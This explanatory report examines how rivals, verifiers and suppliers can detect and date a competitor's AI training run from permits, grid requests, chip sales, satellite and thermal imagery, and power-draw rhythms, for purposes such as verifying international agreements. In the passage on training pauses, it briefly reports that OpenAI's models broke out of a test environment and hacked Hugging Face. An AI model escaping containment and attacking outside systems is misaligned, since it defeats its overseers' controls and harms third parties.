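# How Early and How Precisely Outside Signals Reveal a Rival's AI Training Run

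## What it means to time a training run

A training run is one continuous effort to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, on many chips at once. For the largest language models, this takes weeks to months and occupies a cluster, a set of AI chips networked to work on one job. Developers seldom publish the dates, but competitors and governments have reasons to want them. A company that learns early of a rival's run can change its own plans, and a government that has accepted limits on training will want to know whether others are keeping to them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may be unwilling to hold back their own AI development if they cannot trust other states to do the same.

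Permits and chip orders appear long before a training run, construction takes place in the months before it, and power draw and computer logs appear during it. These traces differ in how early a rival can use them and how precisely they date the run. A large run has no single obvious beginning or end, so dating it takes some care.

### The stages of a run

The run that produces a named model comes near the end of a much longer effort. Developers first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. These estimates have wide error bars, and spending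 is only a proxy for computation, since chips sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, a busy research cluster is weak evidence of a final run, because most of the spending goes on other work.

Pretraining comes next and is the first and longest stage of training. The K2 Team (2026) published training logs for a model of 375 billion parameters in *K2-Horizon*, which make the sequence unusually easy to follow. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of text and code. Mid-training continued this on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, using longer and longer documents. Post-training then shaped the model's skills and behaviour. The team trained five separate experts, including one for search and another for tool use, by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a checker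 scores the attempts and training favours the successful ones. Merging the five took minutes, and a last round of training on worked demonstrations addressed weaknesses found in testing. Post-training took 13.3 days, not counting pauses between stages to prepare data or wait for machines. The team ran evaluations throughout.

Post-training can add substantially to a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes RL in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Yet they scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the gain came from RL, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A rival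 who timed only the pretraining would have missed most of what distinguished o3 from GPT-4o.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, has observed that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its public announcement.

### Where a run starts and ends

Someone reading the job logs from the K2 model's pretraining could reasonably count two runs. After 210,000 steps, the team changed the data mix and set the step counter back to one. They kept the model's parameters but discarded the running record that guides each update.

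Large jobs also tend to start badly. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes problems in training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, on a cluster of 60 servers. At one point the job took more than eight hours to initialise, and throughput fell by over a fifth when engineers went from 16 servers to 60, until they retuned the system. It is unclear which day of such a period should count as the start of the run. A run can also start below full size, since developers can, with some engineering effort, add chips partway through.

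A training run stops and resumes many times before it ends. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. *SPARe* (2026) uses a projection of one failure every five minutes for a system of 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Developers plan for this by using software that saves the model's state at regular checkpoints and restarts the job from the latest one. While pretraining its largest model, the K2 Team went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, and during one bad stretch the job resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times.

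Observers can also mistake a longer pause for the end of training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted RL for two weeks in the summer of 2026 on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller training continued. The halt followed a July incident in which the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

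The true end is harder to see than the start, because RL consists partly of inference, running a model to produce answers as a company does for its customers. The model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, so Denain and Wu assume that chips do less useful computation per hour in RL than in pretraining. A site doing post-training may therefore resemble a site serving users. Developers can also split the work into parallel jobs, like the five K2 experts, or spread it over several places. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that developers trained both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. Someone watching one of those clusters would have seen only part of the run, and perhaps not the last part.

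A workable convention is to time a run from the start of the first full-scale pretraining job to the last post-training update to the model that ships, ignoring interruptions in between. People inside the company can date both endpoints to the hour, while outsiders can only estimate a range of possible times for each.

### How long frontier runs last

Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models released since 2020 has grown about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). The estimate uses the 38 models for which a training duration was available, so it leaves out developers that disclose too little. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI finds slower growth of about 1.2-fold a year.

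The evidence on the lengths themselves is thinner. An older comment from Epoch under the forum post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* puts large runs at up to 90 days and gives Llama 3 as the example. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives three to four months as outsiders' usual estimate for the very largest runs. These figures don't quite fit the trend, since growth of 1.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 90 days in 2024 would give about six months by late 2026. Either Llama 3's run was long for its time, or growth has slowed, or the outsiders' estimates are low. Three to four months is the best available estimate for now, but it is uncertain.

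Economics also limits how long a training run can usefully last. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, while chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run that starts *L* years before that date uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts. Its effective computation is then proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. That makes *g* the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, about 1.40, and the best length about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's own median, which has an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On Epoch AI's trend, frontier runs reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

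Longer runs help a rival in one respect, because a rival who gets evidence shortly after the start has more time to use it before the run ends.

### Signs of capacity and signs of activity

A capacity signal is evidence that a site could host a large run, such as a permit, a grid connection or a finished building. An activity signal is evidence that a run is under way, such as a job log or a characteristic pattern in the power supply.

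Capacity signals can appear a year or more before the first training run at a new site. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks their progress through satellite images and permits.

Permits and construction can't date a second run on an existing cluster, because the developer only has to decide to start it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) quoted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and Lotz (2026) reported it for Axios the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. An outsider with a perfect inventory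 of Anthropic's chips could still have expected the run in November and been wrong by six weeks or more. Amodei's essay corrected the date, but only to the month.

Activity signals avoid this difficulty, but they can be wrong. Training tends to alternate between computing and communicating about once a second, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to detect that rhythm at a site's power meter. As they acknowledge, the method detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so other loads with a similar cycle also trigger it. Any such test has a false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports training when there is none.

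Baker and colleagues make a related distinction. Ruling out undeclared large-scale computing means checking that the use of every known data centre is accounted for and that nobody has a hidden one. Evidence of capacity bears mainly on hidden sites, while checking a known site requires evidence of activity. They class satellite images and open-source information as supplements, less robust than their main methods, which seems right for timing a run at a known site.

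### Three observers

An outsider with no access to the site, such as a competing company or a foreign government, has public documents, satellite images, the developer's own statements and, for governments, whatever their intelligence services collect. Most of this evidence concerns computing capacity rather than particular training runs. The exceptions are leaks, announcements and successful spying.

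A verifier is an outside party allowed to check what a computing site is doing, normally under an agreement. Baker and colleagues, who consider only uses of thousands of chips for multiple months, describe the tools it might have: logging features built into the chips, taps on the network between them, power sensors, and interviews with staff. A verifier could date a run far more closely than an observer without such access. But many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and the developer's government would have to let the verifier in.

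Cloud and power suppliers see signs of activity in the ordinary course of business, because they own the machines or deliver the electricity. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax does all its research computing on cloud services and that Z.ai appears to rely mainly on them, so another company can already see when these developers begin a large job. A rival benefits only if the supplier passes the information on, and how soon that happens depends much more on contracts, law and loyalties than on instruments.

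### The arithmetic of warning

*Reporting delay* is the time between an event and the moment the observing rival can use evidence of it. *Lead time* is the time from that moment to the start of the training run, and is negative if the evidence becomes usable after the start. *Timing resolution* is the width of the interval in which the rival can place the run's start or end using the evidence. *Reaction time* is how long the rival needs to confirm the signal, decide what to do, and have the response take effect. It varies greatly with the response.

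Whether a warning is long enough is then a matter of subtraction:

warning left = deadline − date the evidence is usable − reaction time

A negative result means the rival is that many days too late. The deadline is the moment the rival hopes to beat, which may be the run's start, its end or the model's release. When it is the start, the formula reduces to lead time minus reaction time.

In a hypothetical case, a training run lasts 90 days, the developer releases the model 45 days after the run ends, and a rival needs 60 days to react. One signal becomes usable three hours after the run starts, and another, perhaps a document with a long reporting delay, becomes usable on day 40.

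| Deadline | Day | Warning left, signal usable after three hours | Warning left, signal usable on day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 0 | −60 days | −100 days |
| End of the run | 90 | +30 days | −10 days |
| Release | 135 | +75 days | +35 days |

Even the three-hour signal comes too late to prevent the run from starting. The rival needs 60 days to react, so it would have needed usable evidence 60 days before the run began, when there was no activity to detect. The same signal lets the rival act about 30 days before the run ends. A faster signal would add at most three hours to that margin, whereas cutting the reaction time from 60 days to 30 would double it.

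The rival in this example also knows how long the run will last, which a real rival usually would not. If it has only the outside estimate of three to four months, the run could end anywhere between day 90 and day 120, leaving 30 to 60 days of warning. If the run lasts only two months, no warning is left. Poor timing resolution causes a similar problem, because evidence that a run began sometime in the past 30 days may mean that the whole margin is already gone.

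## Permits, grid requests and chip orders: the earliest documents

Paperwork is the earliest evidence for a rival that hopes to act before a training run starts. If the run depends on a new site, the developer usually spends more than a year beforehand buying land, requesting power, applying for permits and ordering equipment. Outsiders can read some of these documents, which show when the site is due to open, but not when the run will start.

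### From land purchase to first power

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months to get from its announcement to its first running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. For American sites, it allows 30 months if the site waits for a grid connection and 18 if it starts on its own generators. Both estimates are longer than the averages for the underlying projects, 25 and 13 months, because grid queues are growing and the sample may favour fast builders. Companies usually announce a site only once they have a permit, so the paperwork begins earlier still.

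Developers can buy land more than four years before a data centre is delivered, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts. Early land planning is mostly private, and developers often leave it to contractors or hold the land through shell companies, so an outsider may not connect a purchase with AI until much later. Tax agreements are easier to use because a local authority has to approve them and they can identify the developer and the project. Epoch AI used one for the Goodnight data centre in Texas. Neither land purchases nor tax agreements are much help in predicting when a site will open. The British company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt (MW) site, while the first phase of OpenAI's Stargate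 site in Abilene, Texas, was powered up in 13 months.

Developers also request grid connections years ahead, and in several American cities the wait has reached seven to ten years. Grid operators mostly publish totals, which include many speculative requests. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts (GW) of requests from large users, most of them data centres, on a grid whose record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge 311 GW of that, about three-quarters, to be phantom demand. Fees help separate serious requests from speculative ones. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre requests disappear when developers have to pay.

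### Air permits

Air permits are the most useful of the early documents. Data centres normally need them because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and sites that run on gas turbines need them too. An application often lists the address, the owner, the number of buildings and the size of each generator. Epoch AI uses the generator sizes to estimate the site's power, but this is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

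Many American local governments post these documents online, although coverage is uneven and some publish only scanned paper. According to Latitude Media, a large site typically needs more than a year to get power after securing its permits, so an application should give at least a year's notice. The notice can be shorter if a developer doesn't wait for its permits. xAI, for example, ran turbines at its first Memphis site before regulators had issued formal air permits.

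The permit records are unusually well dated for Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure plan for OpenAI's Stargate programme. The state received two air permit applications for the campus's gas-fired power plants on 17 November 2025. The public schedule then had the site operating by the last quarter of 2026, so the applications gave about a year's notice. In December, the state's environment department found them incomplete, partly because the requested emission caps were just below the level that triggers stricter rules. In March, the department ordered a public hearing and moved its decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and applied to use fuel cells instead.

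The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, which was due to start service on 15 August 2026 under its contract. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the route, which made that date impossible. Knuhtsen and colleagues then moved their forecast of first power to 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. A contract can therefore specify an exact day and still be wrong by more than two years. But readers of the later filings could have doubted Oracle's schedule before Oracle changed it.

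### Transformers and turbines

Large transformers, which convert electricity between grid voltage and the voltages that users need, now take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and one manufacturer, GE Vernova, says it has sold out through 2028. Experienced developers therefore order this equipment while they are still planning the site. They also pay deposits to keep their place in the queue, and 10% to 15% is now standard for on-site power.

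An order with a deposit is much better evidence of a real project than a press release, but it is harder to see because the contracts are private and suppliers generally disclose their total backlog rather than each customer's delivery date. Outsiders can still use equipment lead times to check whether an announced schedule is realistic. The New Mexico application, for instance, listed 34 turbines of two models "depending on availability for purchase", which suggested that the developer had not secured them. A site that has neither equipment on order nor a way to buy it second-hand is unlikely to open within a year.

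### Chip orders and quarterly results

Chip purchase commitments can become public about a year before delivery. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company was on track for $500 billion in revenue from its two newest chip generations by the end of 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*. Nvidia had already delivered $150 billion of that. A rival could infer that many chips would reach customers over the next 13 months, but not which buildings would receive them. Some deals name a customer, such as one to supply Saudi Arabia with 400,000 to 600,000 more chips, but leave the delivery dates vague.

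A chipmaker's quarterly results cover chips it has already sold. Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but seldom the number of chips, so Epoch AI splits the revenue by chip model, using the company's comments to investors, and divides by estimated prices. This gave 2.54 million Blackwell-generation chips sold up to October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 3 million. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. The timing is also uncertain, because Nvidia's quarters don't match calendar quarters and Epoch AI converts between them by assuming a constant rate of sales.

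### From sale to deployment

Epoch AI assumes that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold, and uses this lag to work out which chips are inside a building whose opening date it has already estimated. If a Google data centre opened in the first quarter of 2026, for example, Epoch AI looks at the chips Google was acquiring a quarter earlier and assumes a mix of two generations, TPUv6e and TPUv7. It then calculates the number of chips by dividing its estimate of the building's power supply for computing by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server.

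This assumption is much weaker when used in reverse, to predict an opening date from a known sale. A single lag for every site ignores differences between them. Epoch AI's sales figures also count chips that are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. At Abilene, the first Nvidia chips arrived in June 2025 and about 100,000 were running by December, so some chips may have waited a few weeks and none more than six months. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, which keeps the wait short. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts with fixed delivery dates could leave chips in warehouses until a site has power. An allowance of one to six months seems reasonable for now, or longer where power is late.

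Results published about a month after the quarter ends give little warning. If chips go into service one quarter after they are sold, a chip sold on the last day of the quarter starts work about two months after the results appear, while one sold on the first day has already been working for about a month. Someone inside the supply chain would know sooner. Epoch AI assumes that manufacturers use the processor wafers about 12 weeks before the sale, or roughly six months before deployment.

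The following times assume that the developer keeps to its plan. They are rough and apply mainly to new American sites.

| Document | When outsiders can read it | Time before first operation | What it can date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Often not until the announcement | Two to four years or more | Little beyond early interest in a site |
| Tax agreement | Around local approval | Often one to two years | The developer's planned schedule, if included |
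| Grid connection request | Mostly as regional totals | Two years to a decade | When a large power supply might be available |
| Transformer or turbine order | Rarely; suppliers disclose total backlogs | One to five years | The earliest plausible date for power |
| Air permit application | Soon after filing, where posted online | One to two years | The planned opening of particular buildings |
| Chip purchase commitment | When the buyer or seller announces it | Up to about a year | The year or half-year of delivery |
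| Chipmaker's quarterly results | About a month after the quarter | Two months before to one month after | The quarter in which customers received chips |

### How often plans slip

In April 2026, the Financial Times published an analysis by SynMax, a firm that tracks construction by satellite. SynMax judged that nearly 40% of the American data-centre projects due for completion that year were at risk of finishing more than three months late, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026). OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy denied that their sites were behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

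The 40% figure is a forecast. The best count of actual delays comes from the data firm Sightline Climate, which found that 26% of 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Latitude Media. For 2026, Sightline expected 30% to 50% of projects to be late, and Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives a similar range.

Knuhtsen and colleagues object to such figures, and to Sightline's in particular. Over six months, their own forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that those companies and others rent. They argue that Sightline counts too many speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. The criticism is fair, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) supports part of it, reporting that up to 11 GW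 of the capacity in Sightline's report showed no sign of construction. But a forecast that barely changes is not necessarily accurate, and SemiAnalysis had already discounted the implausible announcements. The two results are compatible, because announced dates are often wrong, but an analyst who checks land, power and permits can remove many of the worst ones in advance.

SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) adds that several projects were running ahead of public expectations, while companies had deferred about 4.5 GW to late 2027. It also offers land clearing as a simple test of a project's schedule. Half of the projects originally due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, at least 15 months ahead. Many of those due in late 2027 were not on course to clear theirs that early.

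Individual cases show how late a project can be. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised 50 MW by September 2025, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it delivered the power in January or February. The first building at Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, was due in the second half of 2026. Longport's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* reports that SynMax thought December 2026 was the earliest likely date and the end of 2027 was possible.

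The schedule for the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates slipped further. In October 2024, its owner, Khazna, said the centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later, Khazna said the first phase would be ready in December 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* calls the original schedule aggressive because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. An outsider could have raised the same objection when Khazna announced the schedule.

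Construction can also stop partway. Work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, and Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the phase will open later than planned. Satellite images can show such a pause, but an observer relying only on the original plans would have kept expecting the original opening date.

### An error range for the start date

If 26% to 40% of projects miss their date by more than three months, most open early or no more than about three months late. For a site with land, permits, power and construction in place, a reasonable range is from three months before the announced opening to twelve months after it. The upper end comes from the cases above, because the surveys give less information about how late the other projects are. Khazna's site and Project Jupiter would fall outside that range. A project that exists mainly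 as an announcement could quite possibly open two years late or never open at all.

The start of a training run is harder to predict than the site's opening. Epoch AI notes that companies define "operational" differently. Some use the date a site first draws power, and others use the date its clusters come online. Sites also take time to fill, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a year between the first running chips and full capacity, even for a site of only 100 MW. A small run could begin in the first finished building, but one that needs the whole campus would have to wait until all of it is running.

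Adding that year to the range for the opening gives a window from three months before the announced date to 24 months after it. These 27 months are long enough for six consecutive four-month training runs. The window would be even longer if the developer, once it had the chips it wanted, used them for customers before training.

The earliest date a site could be ready is more useful to know than the latest. Equipment lead times, missing permits and bare ground can all show that a site won't be ready by a given month, and a rival can plan around that. But this rules out only that site, because a developer in a hurry can rent finished capacity or spread the run over clusters it already has.

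### Owners, locations and users

Outsiders can also follow capacity by tracing chip sales to their buyers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how outsiders might find hidden computing capacity under an international agreement. Using Epoch AI's data, it reports that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, belong to known companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

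Far fewer chips have a known location. The facilities that Epoch AI had identified at that point held 15% of the total. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Although the first percentage is of chips and the second is of computing capacity, both central estimates leave more than half of the supply without a known location.

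A chip purchase doesn't reveal where the chips went or who will train on them. A company such as Google or Microsoft can put its chips in any of its many sites. Epoch AI notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, and the rental terms for a particular site are often secret. SynMax describes a deal of about $30 billion under which Google is renting 110,000 chips until June 2029 at Colossus 2, a site that xAI built. Anyone who had followed that site's permits would have expected xAI to do the training. Ownership is also a poor guide to when a run will happen, because a chip lasts for several years and can be used in many runs.

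### Where filings are scarce

These documents are most useful in the United States, where local permits are often public and many of the companies report to investors. Far less is available for China. By mid-2024, China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, according to a Chinese government-affiliated institute cited in Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Yet Globaia's *The Build-out* uses an edition of Epoch AI's data in which only three of the 86 sites are Chinese. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

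Chip orders are similarly hard to see. Epoch AI takes its figures for Huawei's sales from outside analysts. News that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned a large order for a site in Inner Mongolia came from press reports, such as The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

Official documents occasionally surface. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, mostly through satellite images. For one building, a local government announced that a "completion acceptance filing" had gone through around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI allowed three months to install the servers and estimated that the building would begin operating on 22 December. The document appeared only after the building was finished and gave about three months' notice, whereas an American air permit would usually give more than a year.

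## Satellite and thermal images of sites

Satellite images show how much of the site described in a permit application has been built. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. The Federation of American Scientists checked this claim against an image taken 18 days before the announcement and found that large parts of the foundations were still missing. Later images suggest that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a rival who took the announcement literally would have thought the project was about four months further along than it was.

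A rival can buy satellite and thermal images of a site without the consent of the developer or its government. The images show fairly well when construction took place, and a few kinds also indicate whether a building is running.

### From cleared land to working chips

The Federation lists the stages of construction in roughly the order they appear from above: cleared ground, the outline of the data hall, foundations, a steel frame, a roof and cladding, then cooling equipment and a substation. Before the roof goes on, an image may show how many rows of server racks the hall will hold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of large cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby.

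Land clearing gives the longest warning. SynMax's *The Megawatt Is the Bottleneck* reports that the firm has never seen a project cancelled after land clearing. This is the vendor's own count, and a project can still pause for months. Cleared land also reveals little about the building's purpose. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and switched to AI only in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

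The time from land clearing to the first operating building varies more than threefold across five sites in Epoch AI's records: *Colossus 2*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*.

| Site | Clearing begins | First building running | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | March 2024 | July 2025 | 15 months |
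| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | November 2021 | April 2024 | 28 months |

Colossus 2 had a head start because its developer, xAI, began with an existing building.

A finished roof is a better guide to when a building will start operating. Epoch AI assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. It allows more time if cooling or power equipment is still missing. For two buildings in Omaha, it put the interval at six and eight months. At the VNET campus, it allowed only three months, but counted from structural completion, which can come later than the roof. Three to eight months is a fair range for a building that looks nearly finished.

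These intervals are less well measured than they appear. Epoch AI dated the start of operations in the first seven buildings at New Carlisle to June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for more than five months, so the date can't be used to test the five-month rule. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. This confirmed that the seven buildings were working by then, but they could have started at any point in the previous four months or so.

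Cooling units usually go in towards the end of construction, but at the VNET campus, images from February 2025 show chillers in place before any of the five buildings had a complete roof. At Omaha, Epoch AI judged one building operational five months after the equipment around it first looked complete, and the next when its equipment looked only just finished. Complete cooling equipment therefore means that a building could start within about five months or has already started.

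It is harder to estimate when a site will start running from its substation, because a developer in a hurry can start on its own turbines and connect to the grid later. The substation may then be finished after the first chips are running. When a site does depend on the grid, the last substation can be a useful sign of timing. In May 2025, according to the Federation, the Memphis utility was building a substation for xAI's first Colossus site and expected it to deliver power that autumn.

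Newer building methods make all these rules less reliable. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) describes how Meta installed chips in industrial fabric tents before its permanent buildings were finished. An analyst waiting for the permanent roof would have dated that capacity too late. SynMax also found that the median build for American projects due in 2025 took about five months less than older planning models assumed. An analyst could also date capacity too early, since SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* notes a lag between when a data centre becomes operational and when its chips do.

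### How long a gigawatt takes

The timing of a run that needs a whole campus depends on when the campus reaches full size, and the usual yardstick for the largest sites is 1 GW of total power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) reported that reaching 1 GW takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2.

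Colossus 2 took longer. According to Epoch AI's later record, it had 490 MW of IT power (the power available to the computing equipment alone) in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. With cooling and other overheads, the June total was over 1 GW, about 15 and a half months after land clearing. New Carlisle reached 910 MW of IT power in March 2026, after about 25 months. That is about 1.1 GW in total with Epoch AI's usual overhead allowance for a large cloud company. The range should now be about 1.3 to 3.6 years.

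The same figures allow a rough test of forecasts based on images and permits. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Prometheus in May. According to its later records, New Carlisle was about two months late and Colossus 2 about four. Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's most recent list and was probably still short of 1 GW. Revisions to the power estimates may explain part of these gaps, but errors of several months are large for forecasts made only two to six months ahead.

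### How closely images date a change

Analysts can date a change at a site only to the period between the last image without it and the first image that shows it. The length of that period is the timing resolution.

The Federation's image of Ajman from 16 November 2024 shows an early stretch of road on the site, and its next image, from 3 April 2025, shows foundations partly laid. On this evidence alone, work on the foundations could have begun on almost any of the 138 days in between. Guessing the midpoint would limit the error to 69 days, but nothing in the images makes the midpoint more likely than any other date. At Omaha, Epoch AI's dated observations of one building have a gap of nearly seven months, from October 2025 to May 2026.

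The size of the gap depends partly on the satellite. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels 10 metres across, and Epoch AI notes that low-resolution images are available about every three days. These are good enough to date land clearing and new buildings. The Federation recommends a resolution of 50 centimetres or better for identifying most data-centre equipment, and seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally requires a resolution finer than 30 centimetres. Commercial images at this resolution cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and outsiders often have to rely on archived images.

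Cloud further lengthens the gap between clear images. If a satellite passes every three days and cloud hides the site on half of its passes, a clear image arrives every six days on average. If cloud hides the site on four passes in five, the average rises to 15 days, and there is roughly a one-in-ten chance of getting no clear image for a month. Cloudy weather also comes in spells, which makes long gaps more likely than this calculation suggests.

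A rival can order a new image, which satellite companies call tasking, instead of relying on the archive. The rival then has to wait for a suitable satellite pass, a clear sky, delivery and analysis. If a free image shows a finished roof and a sharper image arrives four weeks later with all the cooling units in place, the rival still doesn't know when the last unit went in, which could have been during those four weeks or earlier. Regular orders for a known site help more with dating the installation than a single urgent order, because they also supply an earlier image for comparison.

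Radar satellites send out their own signal, which works at night and passes through cloud. They can detect earthworks and new structures during a cloudy season, but their images are harder to interpret and don't show colour or vapour, which can indicate that a building is in operation. Thermal satellites measure heat. The sharpest published thermal image of a data centre has a resolution of 3.5 metres and comes from SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images.

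| Images | Detail | Best for dating | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Land clearing, new buildings, roofs | Cloud; too coarse for cooling equipment |
| Commercial high-resolution | 50 cm or finer for most equipment | Cooling units, generators, moving fans | Cloud, cost and irregular coverage |
| Radar | Varies by satellite | Earthworks and structures in bad weather | No vapour or colour; harder to interpret |
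| Thermal | 3.5 m in SatVu's example | Equipment starting to give off heat | Cloud; the cause of the heat is unknown |

More frequent images help only up to a point. Suppose a roof was finished sometime between two images taken five months apart, and the building will open three to eight months after the roof was finished. The earliest and latest possible openings are then ten months apart. Daily images would date the roof almost exactly, but would still leave a five-month window for the opening because the work inside the building could take more or less time. Narrowing that window further requires signs that the building is operating.

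### Computing power from cooling equipment

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of how much computing a building can support. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating each unit's capacity to its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. An analyst counts and measures the units in an image and then calculates:

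IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is included because lighting and power supplies also give off heat. Peak PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

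One check of the model used a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the water flow in a permit. This match tests only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI's site record lists just 79 MW of IT power for each running building at Omaha, so the site may have much more cooling than it needs, or Epoch AI may have given other evidence more weight.

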